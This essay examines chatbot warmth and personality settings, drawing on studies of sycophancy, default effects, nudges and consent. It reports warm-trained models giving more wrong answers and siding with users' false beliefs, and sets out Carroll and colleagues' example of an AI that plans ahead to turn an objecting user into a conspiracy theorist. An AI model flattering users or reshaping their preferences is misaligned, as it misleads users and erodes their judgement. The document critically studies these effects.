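Hall and Hart tested something closer to a menu in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Lee's *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026; roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees") describes how 438 participants each picked a romantic or relationship problem that was bothering them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the user's thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with no special instructions.

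People who talked with the affirming chatbot found it more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their own thoughts in more depth. The ordinary chatbot affected appeal, enjoyment and depth of thought much as the affirming one did. Lee reports the direction of these differences but not their size, so we can't tell from them how much a user gains or loses.

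The result for the ordinary chatbot is directly relevant to controls marked More, Default and Less. OpenAI describes its Default as "clear and neutral", so a user could reasonably expect even-handed advice from it. If the default already behaves like an affirming chatbot, choosing More adds warmth to a setting that wasn't neutral. Stanford University (2026), presenting the work of Cheng and colleagues, likewise reports that AI advice by default doesn't tell people they are wrong or give them "tough love".

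Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned and how much they wrote, after a single conversation on one kind of problem. They did not show that the challenged participants made better decisions. Lee also notes that not every conversation is for learning, and that a chatbot that starts arguing with someone at the end of a bad day may be accurate but cruel. A person could understand all this and sensibly choose the affirming chatbot. But they would need to know that they were choosing between enjoyment and being made to think, and a label like "Friendly" covers only the enjoyment.

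### How training for warmth affects accuracy

A provider could object that its slider controls only warmth, not agreement. One experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports this objection. They wrote the replies in two styles, one warm and human-like and the other neutral and machine-like, and found that style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. An assistant can apparently be warm without distorting someone's view of a quarrel, provided that the warmth doesn't change its verdict.

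*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests whether making a model warmer also changes its judgements. The researchers took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one more warmly, explicitly instructing it to preserve the meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from a small open one to GPT-4o itself, by continuing their training on the rewritten answers to shift their behaviour. Each original model and its warm version then answered the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

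The warm models' error rates rose on all four, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.43 points, or about seven extra wrong answers in every hundred. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) and the paper's abstract both give a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average better reflects warmth's overall effect on accuracy.

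The loss of accuracy depended on what else the user wrote. When the user expressed sadness along with the question, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points. When the user stated a wrong belief, as in "I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The University of Oxford gives the example of a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that many people believed he had escaped.

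Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether any retraining would have raised error rates as much. They fine-tuned three of the models on cold versions of the same answers, direct and emotionally flat, and the error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The warm models' answers were shorter, but after adjusting for length, their error rates were still 6.99 points higher on average. So the most likely cause is warmth, or something else that changed when the answers were rewritten to be warm.

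The warm models kept most of their other abilities. They did about as well as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on one of them, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. This weakens OpenAI's assurance that changing ChatGPT's personality doesn't change its abilities or safety rules, because roughly the same could have been said of the warm models, which gave users more wrong answers about medicine.

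Users may already suspect something like this. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship, and most adults know this from experience. Someone who asks for a warmer assistant may well expect gentler criticism of their poems, but they are less likely to expect worse answers about drug dosages. Ibrahim, quoted by the University of Oxford, says that making a chatbot friendlier "might seem like a cosmetic change".

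### From a retrained model to a slider

The 7.43-percentage-point drop in accuracy was measured in fine-tuned models, so it would be wrong to tell ChatGPT users that moving the warmth control to More lowers accuracy by that amount. Fine-tuning changes the numbers inside a model that determine all its answers. A slider can work more simply, by adding a line such as "be warm and encouraging" to the hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's message. This leaves the model itself unchanged and may affect only how it phrases its answers.

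Ibrahim and colleagues also tested this simpler method, giving three of the original models written instructions to be warm. They found similar drops in performance, but these were smaller and varied more between models and tasks. The largest drops came when the user had stated a wrong belief, reaching 14 points in one model and 12 in another. An instruction can therefore change the substance of answers, though nobody could predict from these results how much the answers in a given product would change.

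Providers can also combine the two methods, as OpenAI did for its Nerdy personality. Users can't tell from the menu which method a setting uses.

The results may also not apply to an assistant in December 2026, because the models came from 2024 and, as Ibrahim and colleagues accept, commercial developers may use more sophisticated training. They also accept that few real messages may combine a factual question with a personal disclosure and a show of emotion, so their tests may overstate the risk. On the other hand, they mostly used questions with a single correct answer. Requests for personal advice rarely have one, and they found early signs that the warm models sided too readily with users on those requests as well.

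The Oxford researchers don't argue that warmth has to reduce accuracy. A skilled therapist can disagree with a client kindly, and a company might train a model on examples of this. If that worked, a warning that the model makes more mistakes in its warm setting would be false, so a provider can't simply copy its label from the Oxford results.

A tone control may also be only one of several things that make an assistant agreeable. Researchers at Penn State and MIT found that a chatbot can become more likely to agree with users or mirror their views when it stores details about them during long conversations. Someone who sets warmth to Less but leaves memory on may not realize that they have addressed only part of the problem.

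### Experiments on conversational style

A few researchers have varied an assistant's style in ways that resemble a slider. For *Vibe Check*, presented at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, a Northeastern University team built three versions of one assistant that differed only in how intensely they expressed a personality, and studied how people responded during practical tasks. According to Northeastern Global News (2026), the team also tested several popular chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude that have since been replaced, and found that many of their personality traits were set high by default. *Mind the Style* (2026) compares a friendly chatbot, a direct one, and no chatbot in a map navigation task.

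Style may also affect how much people believe an answer. *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality* (Byeon, Oh and Hsieh, 2026) found that people believed a chatbot's information more if they perceived it as agreeable or conscientious, and less if they perceived it as extraverted. If users perceive warmth as agreeableness and enthusiasm as extraversion, turning up ChatGPT's warmth setting could make its answers more credible, while turning up enthusiasm could make them less so. Few users would probably guess this from the menu.

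*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar. They found that a more conversational chatbot made people less inclined to distrust it as a machine, even when its information was, in their words, "ridiculously wrong".

Evidence is mixed on whether warmth makes an assistant more influential. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* summarises four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni in which people rated personable AI more highly but were more likely to do what robotic-sounding AI told them. A user who turns the warmth down to protect their judgement could therefore end up deferring to the assistant more. Scott-Sharoni's results need not contradict the other findings, since following an instruction is different from believing a claim, but they make it risky to present Less as the safe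 choice.

All these experiments measured outcomes such as satisfaction, credibility, trust and performance. To find out whether people understand a setting, researchers would have to ask them beforehand what they expect it to change, then compare those expectations with the AI's answers. A project in Sinan Aral's research group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy may come closer to such a test. The group doubts that the case against sycophancy is complete, and two of its members are testing how people respond to different levels of it.

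### Whether knowing about an influence disarms it

Even if a provider explained the setting fully, users might be unable to use the explanation. Most experiments on this question concern more basic knowledge, namely that a message comes from an AI.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. On average, the message raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label might therefore have weakened the message slightly, but it can't have removed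 much of its effect.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told participants that a reply came either from an AI or from another person, though an AI had written all the replies. Participants trusted the source less and rated the reply as worse when they thought it came from an AI. Yet replies that agreed with them still made them surer that they were right in the quarrel, by a similar amount whether they thought the reply came from an AI or a person.

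Knowing that they are talking to an AI may make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself either as a person or as an AI. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded than those who thought they were talking to a person. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying with a machine, so they never rehearse the reasons for their own view.

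The messages that Gallegos and colleagues used relied on evidence and expert opinion, and learning that an AI wrote a sound argument gives readers no reason to discount it. These results are therefore weaker evidence against disclosure than they seem. It would be more useful to know how people respond to praise they know is unearned.

Psychologists first tested this on computers long before chatbots. In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or plain feedback. The people in the flattery group knew that the compliments were unrelated to their performance. They still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than people who got plain feedback, and they responded much as the sincerely praised group did. The sample was tiny and the computer far more primitive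 than an AI assistant, but the result is troubling because the flattery changed what people believed about themselves as well as cheering them up, which makes it different from the open placebos.

In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied flattery from a shop with an obvious motive for it. When people thought about the flattery, they corrected for the motive and rated the shop lower, but they also kept a more favourable automatic reaction. Someone who sets an AI to flatter them may likewise tell themselves that its praise for a chapter they wrote means nothing, and still think better of the chapter.

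Some users of AI assistants describe a similar mixture. *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying* (Caddy, 2026) quotes one who finds the praise sycophantic but adds that "it gives me dopamine hits". This person evidently recognises the influence and wants it. They may not be able to tell whether it also alters their opinion of their own work.

The pessimistic reading has exceptions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier experiments, describes one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they carried an AI label. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent, but this didn't affect whether they meant to use the advice. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues had 492 people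 take part in online conversations designed to make strangers feel close. In the emotional conversations, participants felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only when they believed it was human. Knowing that the source is an AI may therefore weaken a setting like "more warmth", which works partly through felt closeness.

Some kinds of information also seem to help people resist persuasion. When Tomaino's participants learned that the AI could be persuaded, or had the goal of changing its mind, they argued with it more, and its advantage over a human persuader shrank. Liao and Sundar found that a tool for checking the chatbot's claims made people more sceptical of them. In both studies, people received something they could act on, whereas an authorship label only identifies the source. A note next to the warmth control might work better if it told users to ask for the strongest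 case against their view than if it only told them the AI was being nice.

### What an informative label would contain

Someone choosing "More warmth" needs to know about effects that could reasonably change their mind, but not how fine-tuning works, just as a patient doesn't need to know how an anaesthetist's equipment works. The experiments suggest at least four such effects.

| What the user would need to know | Evidence for it | What is still missing |
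|---|---|---|
| Warmer answers may contain more mistakes, especially if the user is sad or has already stated a belief | Retrained models made more errors; models with warm instructions did so less consistently | The same test on the product's own control and current model |
| The assistant may agree too readily and leave out the other side | Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and made users surer of themselves | How far each position of the control changes this |
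| Default may already be agreeable | An ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as an affirming one | A published baseline for the current default |
| Knowing about the influence may not stop it | Authorship labels rarely weakened persuasion, and known flattery still worked on a simple computer | An experiment in which people read an accurate label, choose a flattering mode and then use it |

A provider could fit most of this beside a slider: "At warmer settings, the AI may agree with you more than it should, even about facts, and may leave out the other side. This is more likely when you're upset. You may not notice it, even after reading this." Users would learn far more from this than from the word "warmth".

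At present, though, the first sentence would be an educated guess about any particular product. The public evidence supports saying "may" but not giving a number, and it doesn't establish that ChatGPT's warmth control has any such effect on the current model. Putting a vague warning on every friendly setting also has a drawback, because users learn to ignore warnings that turn out to be wrong.

The provider is in the best position to close this gap. Ibrahim and colleagues tested each model's accuracy with only 1,625 questions, before they added emotions and mistaken beliefs to the questions. A provider could put the same questions to its assistant with the control set to More, Default and Less, repeat the test whenever the model changes, and show the results next to the control. It could measure agreement in the same way, using the Reddit dilemmas of Cheng and colleagues. Neither test requires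 a new method or access to private conversations.

Testing whether the label works would take somewhat longer. Researchers would need to show it to some users and not others, ask both groups what they expect from the setting, and later check whether those who read the label discount the praise or seek a second opinion before acting on it. If readers understood the label but the flattery affected them just as much, the provider could fairly say that they had made an informed choice, but not that the label had protected them.

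## How defaults and menus steer the choice

A user could understand every option on a settings screen and still end up with one mainly because the company preselected it. The company may then have too much control over the choice for it to count as consent. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of steering for more than twenty years, mostly by studying organ donation, pensions and cookie banners.

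### Why people keep the default

In some European countries people become organ donors only if they register, while in others they are donors unless they object. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared the two groups in 2003. Where people had to opt in, between 4% and 28% had agreed to donate. Where they had to opt out, between 86% and almost 100% counted as donors.

Countries differ in other ways too, so Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. When the state's default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82% did, and when there was no default and they had to choose, 79% did. Everyone could change the answer with one click, so effort explains little of the gap.

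The effect on actual donations was much smaller. After allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that donation rates were about 16% higher under an opt-out default. Being registered as a donor doesn't always lead to a donation, because families can object and hospitals need the staff and equipment to use the organs. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) likewise treats the default as one factor among many. A persuasion setting faces fewer such obstacles, because the AI starts flattering the user as soon as the mode is on.

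Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, describe three reasons why people keep a default. Keeping it takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever designed the form. They may also treat it as what they already have and judge the alternatives against it. The alternatives then look worse, because losses tend to feel larger than equal gains. When considering the "Less" setting, a user whose assistant has always been warm may notice the encouragement they would lose more than the candour they would gain.

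Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On yes-or-no choices, preselecting an option raised the share of people who chose it by an average of 27 percentage points. The effect was larger for consumer products and services than for other choices, but it varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and in two, people moved away from the default.

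To find out which of the three reasons mattered, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how strongly each experiment involved each of them. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo, but ease made no significant difference. The result for ease is probably not surprising, because few of the experiments made it hard to switch. Outside the laboratory, switching can be very hard. Chile, for instance, once replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* compared six kinds of change and found that changing the effort a choice requires had the largest effects. Changing an assistant's warmth takes effort too, because the user first has to know that the control exists.

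Defaults seem to have the least influence on people who have thought about the matter. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found that the default's advantage was trivial or absent when people took longer to decide. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, disputes that careful thought protects people from nudges, and reports that a nudge's effect depends on whether they already wanted the option. On either view, someone who signs up for help with a cover letter is easy to steer, since they have probably never wondered how much an AI should agree with them.

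### Order, names and the middle option

A company that preselects nothing still has to put the options in some order. Daniel Feenberg and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, studied a weekly email that lists new economics papers in an effectively random order. Readers were about 30% more likely to view, download and later cite the paper listed first. Many of these readers were professional economists choosing what to read in their own field, which suggests that expertise does little to protect people from the effect of order.

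The names of the settings also influence the choice. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which arbitrarily calling a policy "the status quo" made it more attractive. A company could call its flattering mode "Supportive" and the alternative "Harsh", and most people would see which one it wanted them to choose. ChatGPT's list is subtler, but someone who wants frank criticism of a business plan has to decide whether "Candid", "Professional" or "Cynical" will provide it.

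People also tend to avoid extremes. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked some people to choose between cameras costing about $170 and $240, and half chose each. When others could also choose one for about $470, 57% took the $240 camera and only 22% took the cheapest. A provider could use this by adding a "Maximum warmth" setting that hardly anyone wants, so that "More" looks moderate.

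OpenAI has preselected the Default position of ChatGPT's warmth control, given it an official-sounding name, and put it in the middle, so all three effects steer users toward it. OpenAI may have simply drawn the scale in the obvious way, without meaning to steer anyone, but the number of people who stay at Default is still poor evidence of how many prefer it.

The evidence on the number of options is weaker. In a 2000 experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that 30% of shoppers who stopped at a table with six jams bought one, compared with 3% at a table with 24. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 such experiments in 2010 and found an average effect close to zero. OpenAI's Fidji Simo may be right that people prefer a short menu, but a company can't assume that a longer one would deter them. The options it leaves out probably matter more than the menu's length, since a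 user who wants warmth without extra agreement can't choose that if nobody offers it.

### The dispute over nudges

Defaults, ordering and labels are nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, use it for any feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing financial incentives. Since 2022 researchers have argued over whether nudges work at all, and a provider might cite that dispute to play down the effect of its own default.

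Stephanie Mertens and colleagues analyzed 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Two groups replied that this figure was far too high because researchers and journals tend to publish the experiments that work. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, used statistical models to estimate what the missing studies would have shown and got a corrected average of 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

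Neither reply shows that defaults don't work. Szaszi and colleagues exempt defaults from their doubts, citing the pooled results of Jachimowicz and colleagues. Maier and colleagues analysed defaults together with other changes to the structure of a choice. Their corrected average effect for that group was 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43, and they judged the evidence inconclusive.

| Analysis | What it covers | Average effect before correction | After correction |
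|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | All nudges in the data of Mertens and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues | Changes to the structure of the choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | All nudges in the same data | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.08 |
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults only | 0.68 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the correction raised the estimate because the method Jachimowicz and colleagues used suggested that studies with larger effects were missing. They warn that tests for publication bias are unreliable when results vary this much, so it would be unwise to rely on the higher figure.

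The corrections have critics too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the effects in the data were positive. The models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so placing its centre near zero implies that a great many negative results went unpublished. The data would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. One of the largest effects in the collection came from an experiment in which a cafeteria served bigger portions and customers ate more. It is hard to see how an average that includes that experiment could apply to a warmth slider. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, likewise argues that averages over such different nudges are meaningless.

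*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compares nudges in academic journals with 126 trials by two American government teams, which covered more than 23 million people and included unpublished results. Nudges raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and by 1.4 in the government trials. The 2022 version attributes about 70% of the difference to selective publication. The 1.4-point figure, which people often quote as the realistic effect of a nudge, provides almost no evidence about defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that changed a default. The government trials mostly tested things like reminders and clearer letters.

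Providers and critics therefore can't assume that a default has little effect, or that it moves exactly 27 users in every hundred. A provider could measure the effect by randomly assigning new users different defaults and counting how many keep them.

### Cookie banners and dark patterns

Cookie banners are a closer comparison to persuasion settings than organ donation is, because they ask for permission on a screen while people are trying to do something else. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) showed different banners to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more likely to respond when the banner was at the lower left. More accepted tracking when they had only two buttons than when they had to allow each category or company separately, and highlighting or preselecting the accepting option had a large effect. The researchers concluded that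 if websites asked about each purpose with nothing preselected, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party cookies.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met the minimum conditions they derived from European law. They then tested eight common designs on 40 people. Moving the refusal button from the first page to a later one raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the first effect is large for a change that left every option available.

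The equivalent for an assistant would be a welcome screen with a large "Friendly" button and a small link to "other styles". People might resist that more than a cookie banner, since they will be talking to the assistant for months and have some reason to care. They might also resist it less, because a friendlier assistant is immediately pleasant to use, while a tracking cookie gives them nothing to enjoy.

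Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered Americans a dubious data-protection plan and varied how difficult it was to refuse. With a plain choice between accepting and declining, 11.3% accepted. In the mild version, which recommended accepting and required extra steps to decline, 25.8% accepted. In the aggressive version, which also made people wait through further screens of information, 41.9% accepted.

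The mild version more than doubled the number of people who accepted and, unlike the aggressive version, did not make people angry. A company that tracked only complaints would therefore see no problem with a menu that steers users mildly. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version. In a second experiment, hiding information, asking trick questions and making it laborious to refuse were among the most effective tactics. EU law already restricts some of these designs, but their effect on consent does not depend on whether they are legal.

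### How many people change a chatbot's settings

There is much less evidence about AI assistants. One rough indication comes from ChatGPT's old model menu. Until August 2025, users who wanted a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, had to select one from a list. With GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing for them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the share of people using reasoning models on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the Plus plan. Before the change, then, more than nine in ten Plus subscribers did not use reasoning models on a typical day, even though they were paying for access to them. The new default can't account for the whole rise, because the model and its usage limits also changed.

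Figures for personality settings are even scarcer. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but that figure covers only one of several options and gives heavy users more weight, so it doesn't show how many people ever opened the menu. A provider knows exactly how many did. If it wants to defend its assistant's manner by saying that users chose it, it should publish how many made that choice.

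Asking users whether they are happy with a menu is a poor way to tell whether it steers them. Rahman and Adaji (2025), in *Assessing Trustworthiness in Persuasive Prototypes*, showed 449 people two versions of several app screens. One version of a subscription screen had buttons in equal colours and a visible way to skip. The other highlighted the monthly plan and faded the close button. Participants rated the first version 5.2 out of 7 for autonomy and the second 5.0, and 41% preferred the second. This is weak evidence because Rahman and Adaji didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant or record what people would have bought, but it fits the finding that mild steering causes little resentment.

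### An invented example with 1,000 users

Suppose a company has 1,000 users and an assistant with a flattering mode, and that 800 users have the mode on when it is on by default, but 300 do when it is off by default.

Suppose also that no user chooses the opposite of the default because it is the default. The users then fall into three groups: 300 have the mode on whatever the default, 200 have it off whatever the default, and 500 keep whatever the company preselected. When the mode is on by default, those 500 make up 62.5% of the 800 people using it, and their use of it does not show that they prefer it.

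The 62.5% is the minimum for these numbers, because the share rises if some users act contrary to the default. With 50 such people, only 250 would have the mode on in both cases, so 550 of the 800, or about 69%, would be following the default. A weaker default would lower the share. Jachimowicz and colleagues found an average gap of 27 points. With that gap, 570 people would keep the mode when it was on by default, and 270 of them, or about 47%, would be following the default.

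The 500 followers may not dislike flattery. Some would choose it if asked, and others would refuse it or have no opinion. The company can't tell which followers hold which view, or tell the followers apart from the 300 users who truly want the mode, because all 800 have done nothing.

The provider has a more basic problem than the size of the default effect. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, consent is something a person does, so a company that turns the mode on by default has no act of permission from any of the 800, even those who would gladly have given it. It does have one from each of the 300 who turn the mode on when it is off by default.

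If the default were off, 700 people would be without the mode, and 500 of them, or 71%, would have revealed no preference for going without it. A provider might object that this only moves the problem, and some of those people would miss out on something they would enjoy. But the company doesn't need anyone's permission to refrain from flattering them, so a default-off setting may serve some users badly without wronging them. Turning the mode on by default exposes people to an influence that, if it needs consent at all, needs it from each of them.

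### The reply that every menu has some design

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known argument for nudging is that nobody can avoid it. A school cafeteria has to put some food first, and whatever it puts first will sell better. A settings screen similarly needs an order, some labels and a default for people who do nothing. If steering alone were enough to void consent, nobody could validly consent to anything they chose from a list of options.

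This reply refutes the claim that any steering makes a choice invalid. A user who opens the menu, reads that one mode overpraises people's work, and selects it has authorised the overpraise, even if they would have picked another mode had the list been in a different order. Most choices are influenced by things like that. But the reply doesn't apply to a user who never opened the menu, because they haven't made a choice.

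A company that picks a design that keeps most people in flattering mode is responsible for that choice, because it needed some design but could have picked another. The pop-ups that Nouwens and colleagues studied also needed a layout, but that didn't require anyone to hide the button for refusing.

Arguing that the steering is weak doesn't help much either. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, Dung (2025) rejects the view that a less effective nudge is less objectionable, because several of the usual objections don't shrink with the effect. A hidden nudge is just as hidden when it moves few people. Effect size does matter for consent in one respect, since a weaker default leaves fewer users in a mode they didn't care about, but each of those users is in the same position as they would be under a stronger default.

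A provider could avoid preselection by making everyone choose before their first conversation. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, people who had to choose agreed to donate almost as often as those who had to opt out, so in that case the opt-in default had kept willing people from agreeing. A forced choice might likewise show that many users want a warm assistant. If 600 of the 1,000 invented users chose flattering mode when asked plainly, the company would have far better evidence of what users want than if 800 had left it on by default.

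Forcing a choice has drawbacks. When Virginia asked its residents to decide about organ donation, about 24% of the first million people said they were undecided, and a company would still need a setting for users like them. New users also know least about how the assistant behaves. If the company showed them two sample answers side by side, it could repeat the mistake of April 2025, when a flattering model did well in a short trial. The company would probably do better to ask once at the start and again after a few weeks of use.

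Another option is to disclose the default. According to *Not Mere Trickery* (Rea, 2015), critics have argued that defaults work only because people don't notice them. *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this with forms on which people stated what medical care they would want near death. Some forms had answers favouring comfort already ticked, and others had answers favouring a longer life. Without a warning, 46.9% of people given the comfort default chose comfort for specific treatments, against 30.2% of those given the other default, a gap of 17 points. Among people warned in advance, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of 10 points.

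In the terms of the invented example, at least 36% of those who chose comfort under the comfort default were following the default when they had not been warned, compared with 19% after a warning. The warning was fairly strong because it told people that others had received the opposite default, which made it hard to read either default as a recommendation. Defaults had no effect on the broader question of whether to put comfort or survival first. More than three-quarters of every group chose comfort. The choices were hypothetical. The participants were university alumni and newspaper readers and were unusually well educated, so a warning might have less effect on the general public.

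In later experiments, disclosure had even less effect. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants, and 88% of the effects came from defaults. Disclosed nudges influenced behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations, but that difference disappeared in the studies that also included people who had not been nudged. Nearly all the studies took place online or in a laboratory, with little at stake.

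Disclosure therefore removes the complaint that a company steered people secretly, but most people who keep the default still haven't actively chosen it. A notice that reads "we have turned this on for you" is useful mainly because it tells people they can turn the setting off. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* recommends considering disclosure of the designer's intent as well, which would be more revealing for an assistant. If a company wrote "we turned this on because people use the product more", some users would probably reconsider the setting.

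The designer's intent matters because people treat a default as advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever had set them. That response is sensible, and it means a default carries an implied claim that someone has thought about what would suit the user. The claim is roughly true when a pension fund preselects a reasonable savings rate, but if a company preselects flattery because flattered users come back more often, as participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they would, the claim is false, and users who relied on it have been misled about why the option was preselected.

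A default can benefit both sides, and mild warmth may well be what most people would choose. But the company's gain is a reason to ask for better evidence of that, such as the results of a forced choice. The running coach raises little difficulty, because hardly anyone would expect an assistant to nag them about exercise unasked. With the partner-products setting, the company and its partners gain from every user who doesn't notice the ticked box, while the user gains only if the discount is worth more to them than unbiased advice. If the company preselects the cheaper plan with the sales talk included, a customer who clicks "continue" may have agreed only to the price.

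## Whether consent survives the influence it permits

Suppose a company properly asks for a user's permission in January, explaining its assistant's flattering mode in plain words, and she turns it on. In June the company asks whether she wants to keep it, and she says yes. Her second answer seems to be better informed because she has experienced the mode, but she has to assess the assistant using judgement it has spent five months telling her is excellent.

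If the mode has made her worse at spotting bad advice, or fonder of agreement, she would probably say yes in June even if it had harmed her. Her satisfaction would then be weak evidence that her consent was good, because the company could expect it whether or not the mode had harmed her.

A user's later approval is still some evidence, even if the influence helped produce it. People who take up opera often come to love something that used to bore them, and others take their enthusiasm seriously even though going to the opera caused it. They have usually learned to hear what was already in the music. Months of flattery may instead make people less likely to notice faults in their own work.

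### Tying oneself to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster made the story a standard example of self-binding, in which someone who expects their judgement to fail arranges beforehand for it to be overruled. In psychiatry, a "Ulysses contract" is a document in which a patient, while well, asks to be treated during a future manic episode even if they refuse treatment then.

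The running plan resembles this, because the user expects a lapse and asks the assistant in advance to argue against it. The temptation to skip a run comes from the warm bed rather than the assistant. The assistant also has little effect on how the user judges the arrangement, since they can ask themselves after breakfast whether they are glad they went.

"Always take my side" differs from Ulysses's request to be tied to the mast. The user has no particular lapse in mind, the assistant's agreement may itself distort their judgement, and the agreement has no set end. The user is asking for more of an influence that may mislead them, whereas Ulysses asked to be restrained from acting on one.

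Some requests for support do count as self-binding. A woman who gives way in every argument with her domineering brother might ask the assistant to hold her to her decision not to lend him money. She has named the decision and the weakness she expects. Her request is much narrower than "always take my side", which would apply even when her brother was right.

A person's earlier preference shouldn't always override their later one, either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) imagines Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. A runner may have made their plan in an ambitious mood and may now have a sore knee, which is a good reason to stay in bed and one they didn't foresee.

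### Preferences that the AI helps to form

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make some choices by imagining the outcomes and picking the one they prefer. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted recommends it, but becoming a vampire changed what they care about. Someone who hasn't accepted can't know what being a vampire is like, and accepting would change what they care about too. Paul thinks people can still choose rationally by deciding whether they want to discover who they would become.

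Changing a chatbot setting is far less drastic than becoming a vampire, and the user can undo it. But a provider that quotes its contented long-term users relies on much the same kind of testimony as the vampires'. On Paul's suggestion, someone who turns on a flattering mode to find out what it is like has consented only to a trial, which normally has an end.

Carroll and colleagues model the problem mathematically, with a separate way of scoring the AI's actions for each state of mind a person could be in. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores exposure at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each exposure, the total for *n* exposures is −100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100(*n* − 2). This is positive from the third exposure onwards,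 so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert Bob despite his objection.

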